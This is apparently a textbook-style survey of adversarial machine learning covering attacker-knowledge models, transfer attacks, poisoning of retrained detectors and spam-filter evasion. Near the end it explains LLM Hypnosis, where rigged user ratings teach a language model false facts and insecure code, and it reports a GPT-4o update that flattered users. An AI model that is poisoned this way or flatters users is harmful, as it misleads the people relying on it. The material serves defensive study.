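Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested both attackers on a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure, then classified the file with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The attackers could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an embedded object would probably corrupt the file.

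An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always get a malicious file past the simplest version of the detector by adding five to ten keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the algorithm but not the parameters or the training data. This attacker trained a substitute detector on 100 files, a fifth as many as the original had, and did only slightly worse. Most of the tests labeled these files by querying the original detector, but using their true labels gave similar results. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the original detector's training files, and a real attacker might not find such a good match.

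An attack transfers if it was designed against one model and also works on another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain when this happens by treating the target's loss as approximately linear near the original item. If an attacker makes a small change of length ε, the loss then rises by about

ε × |g| × cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the target's loss, |g| is its length, and θ is the angle between g and the direction of the change. An attacker who knows the target makes the change along g, so cos θ is 1, while an attacker with a substitute makes it along the substitute's gradient.

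Suppose an item has two features, the target's gradient is (3, 4), and the substitute's is (4, 3). The substitute's gradient gives more weight to the wrong feature, but the angle θ between the two gradients has a cosine of 24/25, so the attack still has 96% of the effect it would have with full knowledge.

Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes and on how well the two gradients align. Demontis and colleagues add that it also depends on how much the substitute's loss varies with its training data. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks specific to its training set. An attack that climbs one of them may fail even against the same kind of model trained on other data, so a simple substitute often works better. Experiments with handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported this analysis for both evasion and poisoning.

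### What each secret is worth

Suciu and colleagues measured the value of different secrets with a framework called FAIL, which describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack.
- Instances: which labeled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

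Leverage is a capability, while the other three are kinds of knowledge. Suciu and colleagues found that earlier papers often left a dimension unspecified. One well-known evasion attack, for instance, required complete knowledge of the model, but the paper that introduced it did not discuss knowledge of the features.

They then weakened the attacker along one dimension at a time in an evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits and in a poisoning attack called StingRay. StingRay takes training items that resemble a chosen target but belong to another class, and gives them a few of the target's features, so that the learner puts the target in that class. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the real model.

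| Attack | Full knowledge | Some features hidden | Different algorithm or architecture | Less or different training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, handwritten digits | 80% | 3–7% | 10–20% | 18–19% |
| StingRay, photographs | 70% | 63–71% | 65–67% | 62–69% |
| StingRay, Android malware | 50% | 3–12% | 33–35% | 21–29% |

Hiding features gave the most protection in two of the three tests. It also misled attackers about how well their attacks would work. When the poisoners of the malware detector knew only 20% of its features, their attacks succeeded 79% of the time on their own substitute model but 3% of the time on the real detector. With photographs, secrecy of any kind made little difference.

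The figures for evasion probably overstate the value of each secret. The attacker with full knowledge had the target network itself, while an attacker who lacked features, architecture or data had to train a substitute. Some of the drop from 80% may come from using a different network, and no test isolated this effect. The tests also simulated hidden features by cropping the edges of images or removing features from the substitute, whereas a real attacker might find replacements for the missing features.

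### White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses three broader grades of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker is in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or know the features and have data from the same distribution as the training data.

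Researchers don't always use the terms this way. Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge as (D, X, f, w), where the letters stand for the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only a substitute for that item. Their "black-box" attacker, written (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), knows the features but cannot send queries. NIST would call this attacker grey-box. Someone who reads that a system withstood black-box attacks therefore needs to check whether the attacker knew the features and could query the system.

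The PDF attacker with limited knowledge shows how the descriptions differ:

| Scheme | Description of the same attacker |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Knows the algorithm and the feature space, and has partial knowledge of the data |
| Biggio and colleagues | Limited knowledge: has the features, the algorithm and feedback, but not the training data or the parameters |
| Demontis and colleagues | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
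| FAIL | Features: all. Algorithm: the real one. Instances: 100 other files. Leverage: all keyword counts |
| NIST | Grey-box |

FAIL gives the most detail, but it defines leverage as a set of features, so it does not record that the attacker can only raise the counts. FAIL treats the number of queries as a separate limit on the attacker's budget. The list (D, X, f, w) does not include queries, and "grey-box" fits many attackers who know much more or much less than this one.

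### Kerckhoffs' principle

The results for hidden features might tempt a designer to rely on secrecy. The standard argument against this goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs:

1. Secrets about how a system works tend to get out.
2. If a system's security depends on such a secret, it fails when the secret gets out.
3. A designer should therefore make the system secure even against an attacker who knows how it works.

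The first premise is most convincing for the algorithm and weaker for the training data, which an organisation may be able to protect for years. The second premise is true of whatever part of the security depends on the secret. In Suciu and colleagues' tests on the malware detector, learning the hidden features would raise an attacker's success rate from 12% or less to 50%. The detector would lose most of its protection but still be of some use, and its owner might not notice the loss.

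The conclusion is only that a designer shouldn't count on secrecy, which may still have some value. Huang and colleagues state the principle fairly mildly, ruling out only "unrealistic expectations of secrecy". Biggio, Corona and colleagues likewise accept secrets that the designer can justify.

Huang and colleagues also raise the main objection to assuming that an attacker knows the algorithm, the features and all the data. Such an attacker can reconstruct the classifier exactly and work out the best attack on it, so if real attackers know much less, the analysis is too pessimistic and a designer might reject a learner that would do well in practice. Huang and colleagues propose deciding what a realistic attacker could know and then measuring how much each kind of information helps the attacker. They generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and often at least something about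 the training data, such as its distribution.

Testing against an all-knowing attacker is still useful because it shows how badly the classifier could do. If the classifier does well, it will do at least as well against an attacker who knows less. Otherwise, further tests are needed to find out how a less informed attacker would do. In the traffic experiments, even an attacker who saw only a single link could do serious damage.

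### A learner may have no key

In cryptography, a designer can publish everything about a cipher except the key. The key is random, its owner can replace it if it leaks, and with a good cipher a nearly correct key is useless.

A learner has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. The natural candidates are the training data and the parameters, but an operator can't easily replace either. SpamBayes produces the same scores if it retrains on the same mail, and similar scores if it trains on similar mail. An attacker with similar data can therefore often estimate the real parameters closely. These estimates are useful even if some are wrong, as the substitute with 96% of the full effect shows.

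A secret random component, such as a random starting point for training, would be more like a key. Huang and colleagues point out that it helps only if it changes the outcome, and many starting points may lead to the same classifier. In 2011 they knew of no strong guarantees that such randomness would provide security, although privacy-preserving learners use randomness to obtain privacy guarantees.

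NIST also notes that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under certain conditions, whereas nobody has comparable proofs, based on information theory, for the widely used learning algorithms. Most defences for these algorithms are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

The argument against relying on secrets still holds despite these differences, because a learner's secrets can also get out and are harder to replace. But the designer of a learner gives up more by following the principle. Assuming that attackers know everything about a learner may leave the designer without any secret like the key that still protects messages after a cipher is published.

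### Knowing the defence

An attacker may also know which defences are in use. NIST counts this as part of white-box knowledge, and uses the term "adaptive" for attacks that take the defence into account. For example, a limit on the length of training messages would completely stop the original dictionary attack in a test, but an attacker who knows about the limit can split the dictionary across several messages. The test would measure only how well the filter performs against an attacker unaware of the limit.

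The RONI defence has a similar weakness, because it measures each training item's effect on accuracy separately. An attacker who knows about the defence can use items that each do little harm but together cause the intended error. StingRay selects its items this way. When Suciu and colleagues tried RONI on 97 successful attacks against the malware detector, it prevented none.

Evaluations can also go wrong by underestimating an attacker who uses a substitute model. Many image classifiers are defended against small changes to their inputs, for example by training on altered images. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended substitutes, even against defended targets. They tested nine attacks using 181 models and found that attacks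 on defended targets generally worked better when the substitute was defended too.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the best attack with an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points. The best attack with a defended substitute raised it by 17.2 points, or 3.73 times as much. Just knowing that the target had a defence was useful, because the attacker did not need to copy that defence and the robustness of the substitute made little difference.

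A fair test lets the attacker design the attack against the whole system, including the defence. Even if the testers find no successful attack, one may still exist.

### Whether to announce a defence

If knowing that a model has a defence helps attackers, the defender might want to keep its existence secret. Fenaux and colleagues used their results to calculate how much this secrecy helps. The table shows the error rates that one attack, VNI-FGSM, caused on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

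| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce which model they use should choose a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender can keep the choice secret, they do slightly better by picking at random, using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Secrecy then lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker uses.

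Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. Secrecy is useful only if the defender gains by being unpredictable. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, a defended model made fewer errors against both kinds of substitute, so the defender had no reason to use any other model and gained nothing by hiding the choice. If the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy gained the defender nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

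Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but their calculation assumes that a transparent defender must commit to one type of model. A defender could instead announce that they use an undefended model 21.53% of the time, and hide only which model is running. The error rate would still be 36.07%, because knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since the method is public and the random choice works like a key that the defender can replace. It would fail if the attacker could identify the running model by sending it a few test images.

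### Inferring what an attacker knows

A defender can't always work out what attackers know from their attacks, because attackers with different knowledge can make exactly the same attack. Suppose a classifier adds up two weighted features, and an attacker wants to change its score as much as possible within a budget. Changing the features by a₁ and a₂ uses c₁a₁² + c₂a₂² of this budget.

| | Believed weights | Costs c₁, c₂ | Budget | Best attack (a₁, a₂) |
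|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 5 | (1, 2) |
| Second attacker | 1 and 1 | 1 and ½ | 3 | (1, 2) |

The defender sees the same attack from both attackers. The first changes the second feature more because they think it matters more, and the second does so because it is easier to change.

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear learners. It describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and objective. For any attack and any choice of two of these, some version of the third makes the attack optimal. So even a defender who knew an attacker's exact objective and capabilities could not deduce from one attack what the attacker believed about the classifier. It would therefore be risky to assume that attackers know little because their past attacks look uninformed.

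SHERLOC is a method for finding an attacker who would have made the observed attacks. In simulations, it usually reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but was much worse at identifying the attacker. Attacks on more complex learners reveal more about the attacker, because the best attack varies from item to item. In tests on artificial data with 12 features and a quadratic learner, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective almost exactly. Its score for the attacker's knowledge was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess. Observing 5,000 attacks instead of 100 hardly improved that score.

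An incorrect reconstruction can still help the defender. Choi and colleagues trained classifiers to resist the attacker that SHERLOC had inferred, and compared them with classifiers trained to resist the real one. When the attacker's knowledge was the unknown part, training against the inferred attacker gave 89 to 100% of the improvement from training against the real one. In a test with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, it gave 95 to 97%, even though SHERLOC had recovered almost nothing about the attacker's actual beliefs. But even training against the real attacker raised the probability that this classifier gave to the correct digit by only about 0.065.

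## Retraining, and how small attacks accumulate

The game Huang and colleagues describe has a single round of training. They explain in a footnote that the attacker does not need to adapt A(train) along the way unless the data drifts and the defender retrains. But SpamBayes and the traffic detector both retrain regularly, as do many other systems that face attackers.

### What a second round adds

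When a system is retrained, the current model usually helps to select or label the next model's training data. Without that influence, repeated training would just be the same game played many times. In the Berkeley group's multi-week experiments, the traffic detector discarded the time slices it had flagged and retrained on the rest.

A spam filter affects its future training data by influencing which messages its user corrects. Huang and colleagues point out that people who find an attack message among their normal mail may retrain the filter on it, but are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. If the filter treats every uncorrected classification as right, each legitimate message it wrongly blocks becomes further evidence against the words in it. A dictionary attack could therefore go on doing damage after the attacker has stopped.

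Retraining also helps the defender because it can make an attacker's knowledge of the old model obsolete. Huang and colleagues thought retraining was perhaps the most desirable aspect of learning against an opponent, and also the least understood.

### Dragging a detector towards a target

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort an attacker needs over repeated rounds of retraining against a deliberately simple detector. The detector treats each item as a point in space and accepts it as normal if it lies within a fixed distance R of the mean of the training data. The accepted region is therefore a ball, or a hypersphere in higher dimensions. After each round, the detector adds the accepted points to its training data and recalculates the mean. It never trains on points it has flagged.

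The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the ball. In the model, they know everything about the detector and supply all the new data. Their best strategy is to place points on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector accepts these points, the mean moves towards them, and the ball moves with it. In the next round, the attacker places points on the new edge. Each round moves the mean by at most one radius, however many points the attacker adds, but there is no limit to how far it can move over many rounds.

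Let M(i) be the total number of attack points after i rounds, and suppose for now that the detector has no other data. The first round then moves the mean by a full radius. In each later round, the new points lie one radius ahead of the old mean and make up a share 1 − M(i−1)/M(i) of all the data, so the mean moves by that share of a radius. After T rounds, the total displacement in radii is

D = T − Σ M(i−1)/M(i), summed from i = 2 to T

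A large batch of points moves the mean further in its own round but makes it harder to move later, because the points stay in the data. To find the cheapest attack, let M(1) = 1 and let M be the final total. The T − 1 ratios in the sum then multiply to 1/M. Numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so

D ≤ T − (T − 1) × M^(−1/(T−1))

Rearranging this gives the minimum effort for a displacement D, which has to be less than T:

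M ≥ [(T − 1)/(T − D)]^(T−1)

Suppose the intrusion is four radii from the mean, so the ball must move by D = 3. With four rounds, the attacker needs 27 points, in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. The first batch moves the mean by one radius and each of the others moves it by two-thirds of a radius. With ten rounds, the bound falls to 9.6 points, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e^(D−1), or about 7.4. The attacker can't quite reach this limit, because points come in whole numbers. The best they can do is add one point per round. The kth point then moves the mean by 1/k of a radius, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … first exceeds 3 at the eleventh term, so the attacker needs 11 points instead of 27.

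These numbers are small because the detector started with no honest data. If it already has N points, the kth attack point moves the mean by only about 1/(N + k) of a radius. Adding up these steps gives a total of about ln(1 + M/N), so the attacker needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With N = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker needs about 19,086 points, which make up 95% of the training data by the end. Each further radius multiplies the number of points needed by roughly 2.7.

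### The price of never forgetting

The attacker's effort grows exponentially because the detector keeps all its data, so each new point counts for less than the one before. Honest points lose influence in the same way. Suppose a detector has collected 1,000 points a week for a year and normal traffic then settles at a new level. After another year, the mean will have moved only halfway to that level. If the new traffic lies outside the ball, the detector flags it and never trains on it, so it doesn't adapt at all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector adapts less and less to normal changes, although adapting to change is the reason for retraining.

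In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov studied what happens if the same detector keeps only a fixed number of points, n, and discards one whenever it accepts a new one. In the simplest version, it removes a point's worth of weight from the current mean. Each attack point then moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, however many came before, so after i attack points

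D = i/n

The attacker's progress is now linear. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, and discarding the oldest point is no safer. The table compares the attacker's effort against two detectors that start with 1,000 points, one that keeps every point and one that always keeps 1,000.

| Displacement in radii | Attack points needed if the detector keeps everything | If it keeps 1,000 points |
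|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 10 | About 22 million | 10,000 |

In simulations, Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker still makes linear progress when the learner discards whichever old point is closest to the new one. Under this rule, an attacker who keeps adding points in one place mostly replaces their own, but they can choose positions that replace honest points instead. With data in many dimensions, progress was even faster than against the simplest rule. Kloft and Laskov also tried this attack on real web requests, with a window of 250 points and 20 different exploits, and the attacker never had to add more than 35% of the number of points in the window.

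### When honest data keeps arriving

In these calculations, the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a share ν of it, while the rest comes from honest users whose average stays at the original mean. An attack point still pushes the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull gets stronger as the mean moves away. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the displacement never exceeds

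D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii, even with unlimited time. Moving it by three radii would require 75%. For a given share, the limit is the same whether the detector uses a window of any size or keeps all its data. The amount of data kept affects only how quickly the attacker approaches the limit.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In reality, as the ball moves, some honest points fall outside it and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false positive rate exceeds a threshold α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The limit then becomes

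D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053. The operator can hold new data back, for example for 24 hours, to measure the false positive rate before the detector trains on that data.

On real web traffic, the 20 exploits typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For the exploit that Kloft and Laskov simulated, the theory predicted a critical share of 15.2%, and the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Such a share would be hard to supply on a busy site but may be easy on a quiet one.

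The exponential bound also gives less protection over such short distances. With 1,000 initial points, moving the mean by 0.18 radii takes about 197 attack points if the detector keeps all its data and 180 if it doesn't. Keeping all the data therefore gives strong protection only against intrusions that look very different from normal traffic.

### The Boiling Frog attack

The traffic detector based on principal components has no such formula, but the Berkeley group tested a gradual attack on it, named Boiling Frog after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the temperature rises slowly enough. The attacker adds a little chaff to the target flow in the first week and more each week after. Every week, the detector discards the time slices that the previous week's model flags and retrains on the rest. Some chaff gets through, so the new model tolerates slightly more of it.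 Once the tolerance has grown enough, the attacker stops adding chaff and launches the flood.

Nelson tested four schedules that increased average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods.

| Weekly growth | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| 15% | More than 70% after three weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks |
| 2% | More than 50% after ten weeks |

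The 1% schedule was slower still. Filtering with the previous week's model did little to stop any of these attacks. On the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. On the 15% schedule, it rejected much more at first, but after a month the rate had fallen to the same level because the filtering model had been poisoned by then. But the group's more robust detector rejected more and more of the chaff on the two faster schedules.

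To make the detector miss half of all floods after a single week of poisoning, an attacker would have to raise traffic by about 18%. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, so the gradual attack saves little traffic in total. Its main advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

Nelson simulated the traffic for this experiment. The real record from the Abilene network changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly from week to week, even without an attack. The simulated traffic had daily and weekly cycles but no long-term drift, which should make the detector's task as easy as possible. On a real network, an operator would find it harder to tell slowly growing chaff from ordinary growth. But a detector that can't cope with ordinary growth would do little to stop an attacker, even one who added no chaff.

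### Why low regret is not the same as security

The theory of online learning offers guarantees that hold for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an opponent. Nelson describes how a defender could use them. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. After each prediction, the defender learns the true label. The regret with respect to one expert, after K predictions, is

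R = Σ (loss of the combined prediction − loss of the expert's prediction)

With some methods, even the largest of these regrets grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per prediction approaches zero. If each error adds one point of loss, a standard bound on the expected regret with E experts is √(½ K ln E). With ten spam filters and 10,000 messages, the combination would make at most about 107 more errors, on average, than the best of the ten, even though nobody knew in advance which filter would be best.

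This helps against an attacker, who now needs an attack that works on all the experts. A defender who discovers a successful attack can also add a new expert designed to stop it. But the guarantee is relative to the best expert on the data that actually arrived, and an attacker who watches the defender can change that data.

Suppose a defender combines two filters, A and B, and a spammer sends one test message. Filter A would block it, but the combination happens to follow B and lets it through. Encouraged, the spammer writes 1,000 more messages that get past both filters. The combination has made 1,001 errors, and A would have made 1,000 on the same messages, so the regret with respect to A is 1. But if the defender had used A alone, A would have blocked the test message and the spammer might have given up, leaving the defender with no errors.

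In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares the defender's losses with those the defender would have had by following another policy from the start. No method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, because an opponent with a long memory can let a single early choice determine all later losses.

Low regret also means little if every expert is bad, because regret is measured against the best expert. If ten filters all miss the same attack, their combination can miss it too and still have low regret. Nelson therefore treats finding good experts as a separate problem, and considers it an open question how to design a set of experts that is hard to attack as a group.

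The method also depends on correct labels. A network operator may never find out that the detector missed a flood, and spammers who report their own messages as legitimate can make a good expert look bad. Finally, the bound counts all errors equally, but a targeted attacker needs only one false negative, which a guarantee that allows 107 extra errors doesn't rule out.

### Poisoning one task in a sequence

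Machine learning researchers now study repeated training under the name continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another, usually without access to most of the earlier data. A common method adds a penalty for changing the model too much. For task t, it chooses the parameters w that minimise

(average loss on task t) + ½ ‖w − w(t−1)‖²

where w(t−1) are the parameters after the previous task and the distance gives more weight to some parameters than to others. A heavier penalty preserves more of what the model has learned but makes it slower to adapt, much as a larger window does for the simple detector.

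*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines when methods of this kind can guarantee that the model's excess error approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. The guarantee depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each change is, and whether the changes push in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Consistent direction | Can the defender guarantee that the error vanishes? |
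|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, by checking each task |
| A fixed share | Limited | No | Yes |

In the first case, the defender can't distinguish the poison from a legitimate change in the tasks. Despite the negative results, the damage an attacker does can still be limited. With the simple detector, for example, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data permanently shifts the mean, but only by about 0.05 radii.

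When the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, the defender can look for unusually large updates. But a large update could come from either a bad task pulling a good model away or a good task pulling a bad model back. Hu and Duan solve this by comparing the last two updates so that the effect of everything earlier cancels.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each task moves it halfway from its current value to the task's best value. Twice the latest update minus the previous update then equals the difference between the best values of the last two tasks. If the parameter is at 0 and the best value for clean tasks is also 0, a poisoned task with a best value of 10 moves it to 5. Two clean tasks then move it to 2.5 and 1.25. The score, which is the size of the difference, is 10 for the poisoned task, 10 for the first clean task after it, and 0 for the second, although the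 parameter is still moving. When the score is unusually high, the defender can't tell which of the last two tasks is bad, so they discard both and restore the model from before those tasks.

For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that this check keeps the excess error within a bound proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T the total, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound. They also tested the check on two collections of small images, dividing each into 100 tasks and poisoning ten of them, and it detected all the attacks. On one collection, the model's accuracy alone would have given little sign of the attacks.

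These attacks caused obvious peaks in the score, so the experiments show little about an attacker who keeps each change small. A Boiling Frog attacker poisons every round and always pushes in the same direction. This is the case in the first row of the table, where no guarantee is possible.

But an attacker doesn't need many rounds to do harm. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can alter the data for only one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker applies standard image corruptions, such as blurring, and leaves the labels correct. In one version, the attacker corrupts images from only half the task's classes, so that the model learns to recognise the blur instead of the objects.

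Pawlak and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same partly corrupted images. The corruption did not affect performance on the clean classes when the model trained on all the classes together, but when it learned them as a sequence of tasks, the poisoned task harmed its performance on earlier and later tasks. The methods they tested keep no examples from earlier tasks. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that keeps some clean examples resisted poisoning better than one that keeps none, because it trained on those examples alongside the poisoned data.

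An attacker's share of the data can change from one update to the next. A company that supplies 10% of a model's training data over a year might supply all of it for one update. The limit ν/(1 − ν) assumes that honest and hostile data arrive thoroughly mixed, so it doesn't cover a model that trains on only one supplier's data for a whole update. Pawlak and colleagues suggest saving the model before each task, testing it afterwards and restoring the saved version if the test indicates poisoning. They set the test's threshold using a task near the start of the sequence, which the defender has to assume is clean.

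### Learning from users

When a system learns from users' reactions, anyone with an account can contribute to its training data. Spammers used this against Gmail by reporting their own mail as "not spam". The most famous supposed example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, but it is weak evidence about the poisoning of online learners. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, after users had got it to post racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain how the system learned. Some of the offensive posts came from a "repeat after me" function, which copied users' words and required no learning.

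The evidence for language models is better. *LLM Hypnosis* (Almog Hilel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and a poisoned one, such as a false claim, and then gives the poisoned answer a good rating. When the developer later trains the model on such ratings, it becomes more likely to give the poisoned answer in response to other users' ordinary prompts. The researchers used this method to teach models false facts and insecure programming habits. The model generates the answers used to retrain it, and the attacker only has to choose among them.

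User feedback can also make a model's behaviour worse without any attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept this tendency in check. The usual pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days.

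## Probing and evading a finished classifier

A classifier's decision rule stays fixed between retrainings. During that time, an attacker may probe the classifier, evade it, or do both. A competitor, for example, might query it only to copy it, without trying to evade it.

### Mimicry, good words and missing features

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors similar to stide, which flag any short sequence of system calls, typically six calls long, that doesn't occur in normal use. Suppose an intruder takes over a mail program, adds a back door to the password file and then starts listening for network connections. Mail programs don't normally do these things one right after the other, so the detector flags the sequence.

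An attacker can evade a detector that checks runs of six system calls by padding the exploit with calls that have no effect, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, until every run looks normal. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding. They rewrote an existing exploit so that a real detector, pH, missed it. The attacker can do all the planning offline, because the same software on a similar machine produces a similar record of normal behaviour. Most such detectors also ignored the details of each call, so opening the password file looked the same as opening a harmless library file.

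Spammers do something similar when they add words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which sets the weights of all the words jointly.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
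|---|---|---|
| Common in public text, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

To test words, the spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The filter only just classifies the result as spam, so adding a single word that it associates with legitimate mail is enough to get the message through again. The spammer then adds each word in the dictionary to this message in turn to see which ones work. Finding the best words takes many more tests, which may be worthwhile for someone with 10 million messages to send but not for someone attacking a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them.

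An attacker can also remove the features that reveal an item as malicious. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) presents classifiers designed for an opponent who deletes the few features whose loss would hurt the classifier most. To withstand this, a classifier has to spread its weight over many features.

### When the defender anticipates the disguise

Disguising an item usually makes it less useful to the attacker. A common way to measure this cost is to add up the changes to the features, each multiplied by how much the attacker minds it:

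A(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

Here xᴬ is the item the attacker would ideally send, x is the disguised version, and cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, cᵢ would be far higher for removing the link to the shop than for adding an innocent word.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) uses such costs to build the anticipating filter mentioned earlier. Its spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one point per added word, so up to 20 words are worth adding. The spammer finds the disguise that gets past an ordinary naive Bayes filter and loses the fewest points. The defender works out the same disguises and, for each incoming message, adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it.

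On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. The anticipating filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't know about the new filter, which makes extra errors if the spammer changes nothing. The new filter gives a message zero probability of being spam if the original filter would have flagged it and the spammer could have disguised it at an acceptable cost. Both conditions hold for all 387 undisguised messages that the original filter caught, so they would all get past the new filter unchanged.

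Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated play, in which the spammer learned a naive Bayes approximation of each new filter. The anticipating filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but when the spammer attacked by adding words, the game never stabilized. The spammer filled each batch of spam with words that the current filter associated with legitimate mail, which weakened that association in the next filter. The spammer then switched to other words, and the old ones became associated with legitimate mail again.

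### Near-optimal evasion

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and can submit any other items to see how the classifier labels them. The aim is to find an accepted item whose cost to the attacker is at most k times the lowest cost of any accepted item. The number of queries must be polynomial in the size of the problem, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

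Linear classifiers with continuous features are easy to evade in this sense. Such a classifier flags an item if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Suppose the sum is 6 above the threshold, and two features have weights of 3 and 2 and cost 2 and 1 per unit to change. Changing the first feature by 2 units costs 4, while changing the second by 3 units costs 3. With this kind of cost, changing both features never costs less than changing the better one alone. The attacker can therefore estimate each weight with a series of queries and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can keep the cost within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the minimum.

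Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the classifier's decision is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can get within a factor of 2 of the fewest changes needed without solving that problem. They start from an accepted message and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes.

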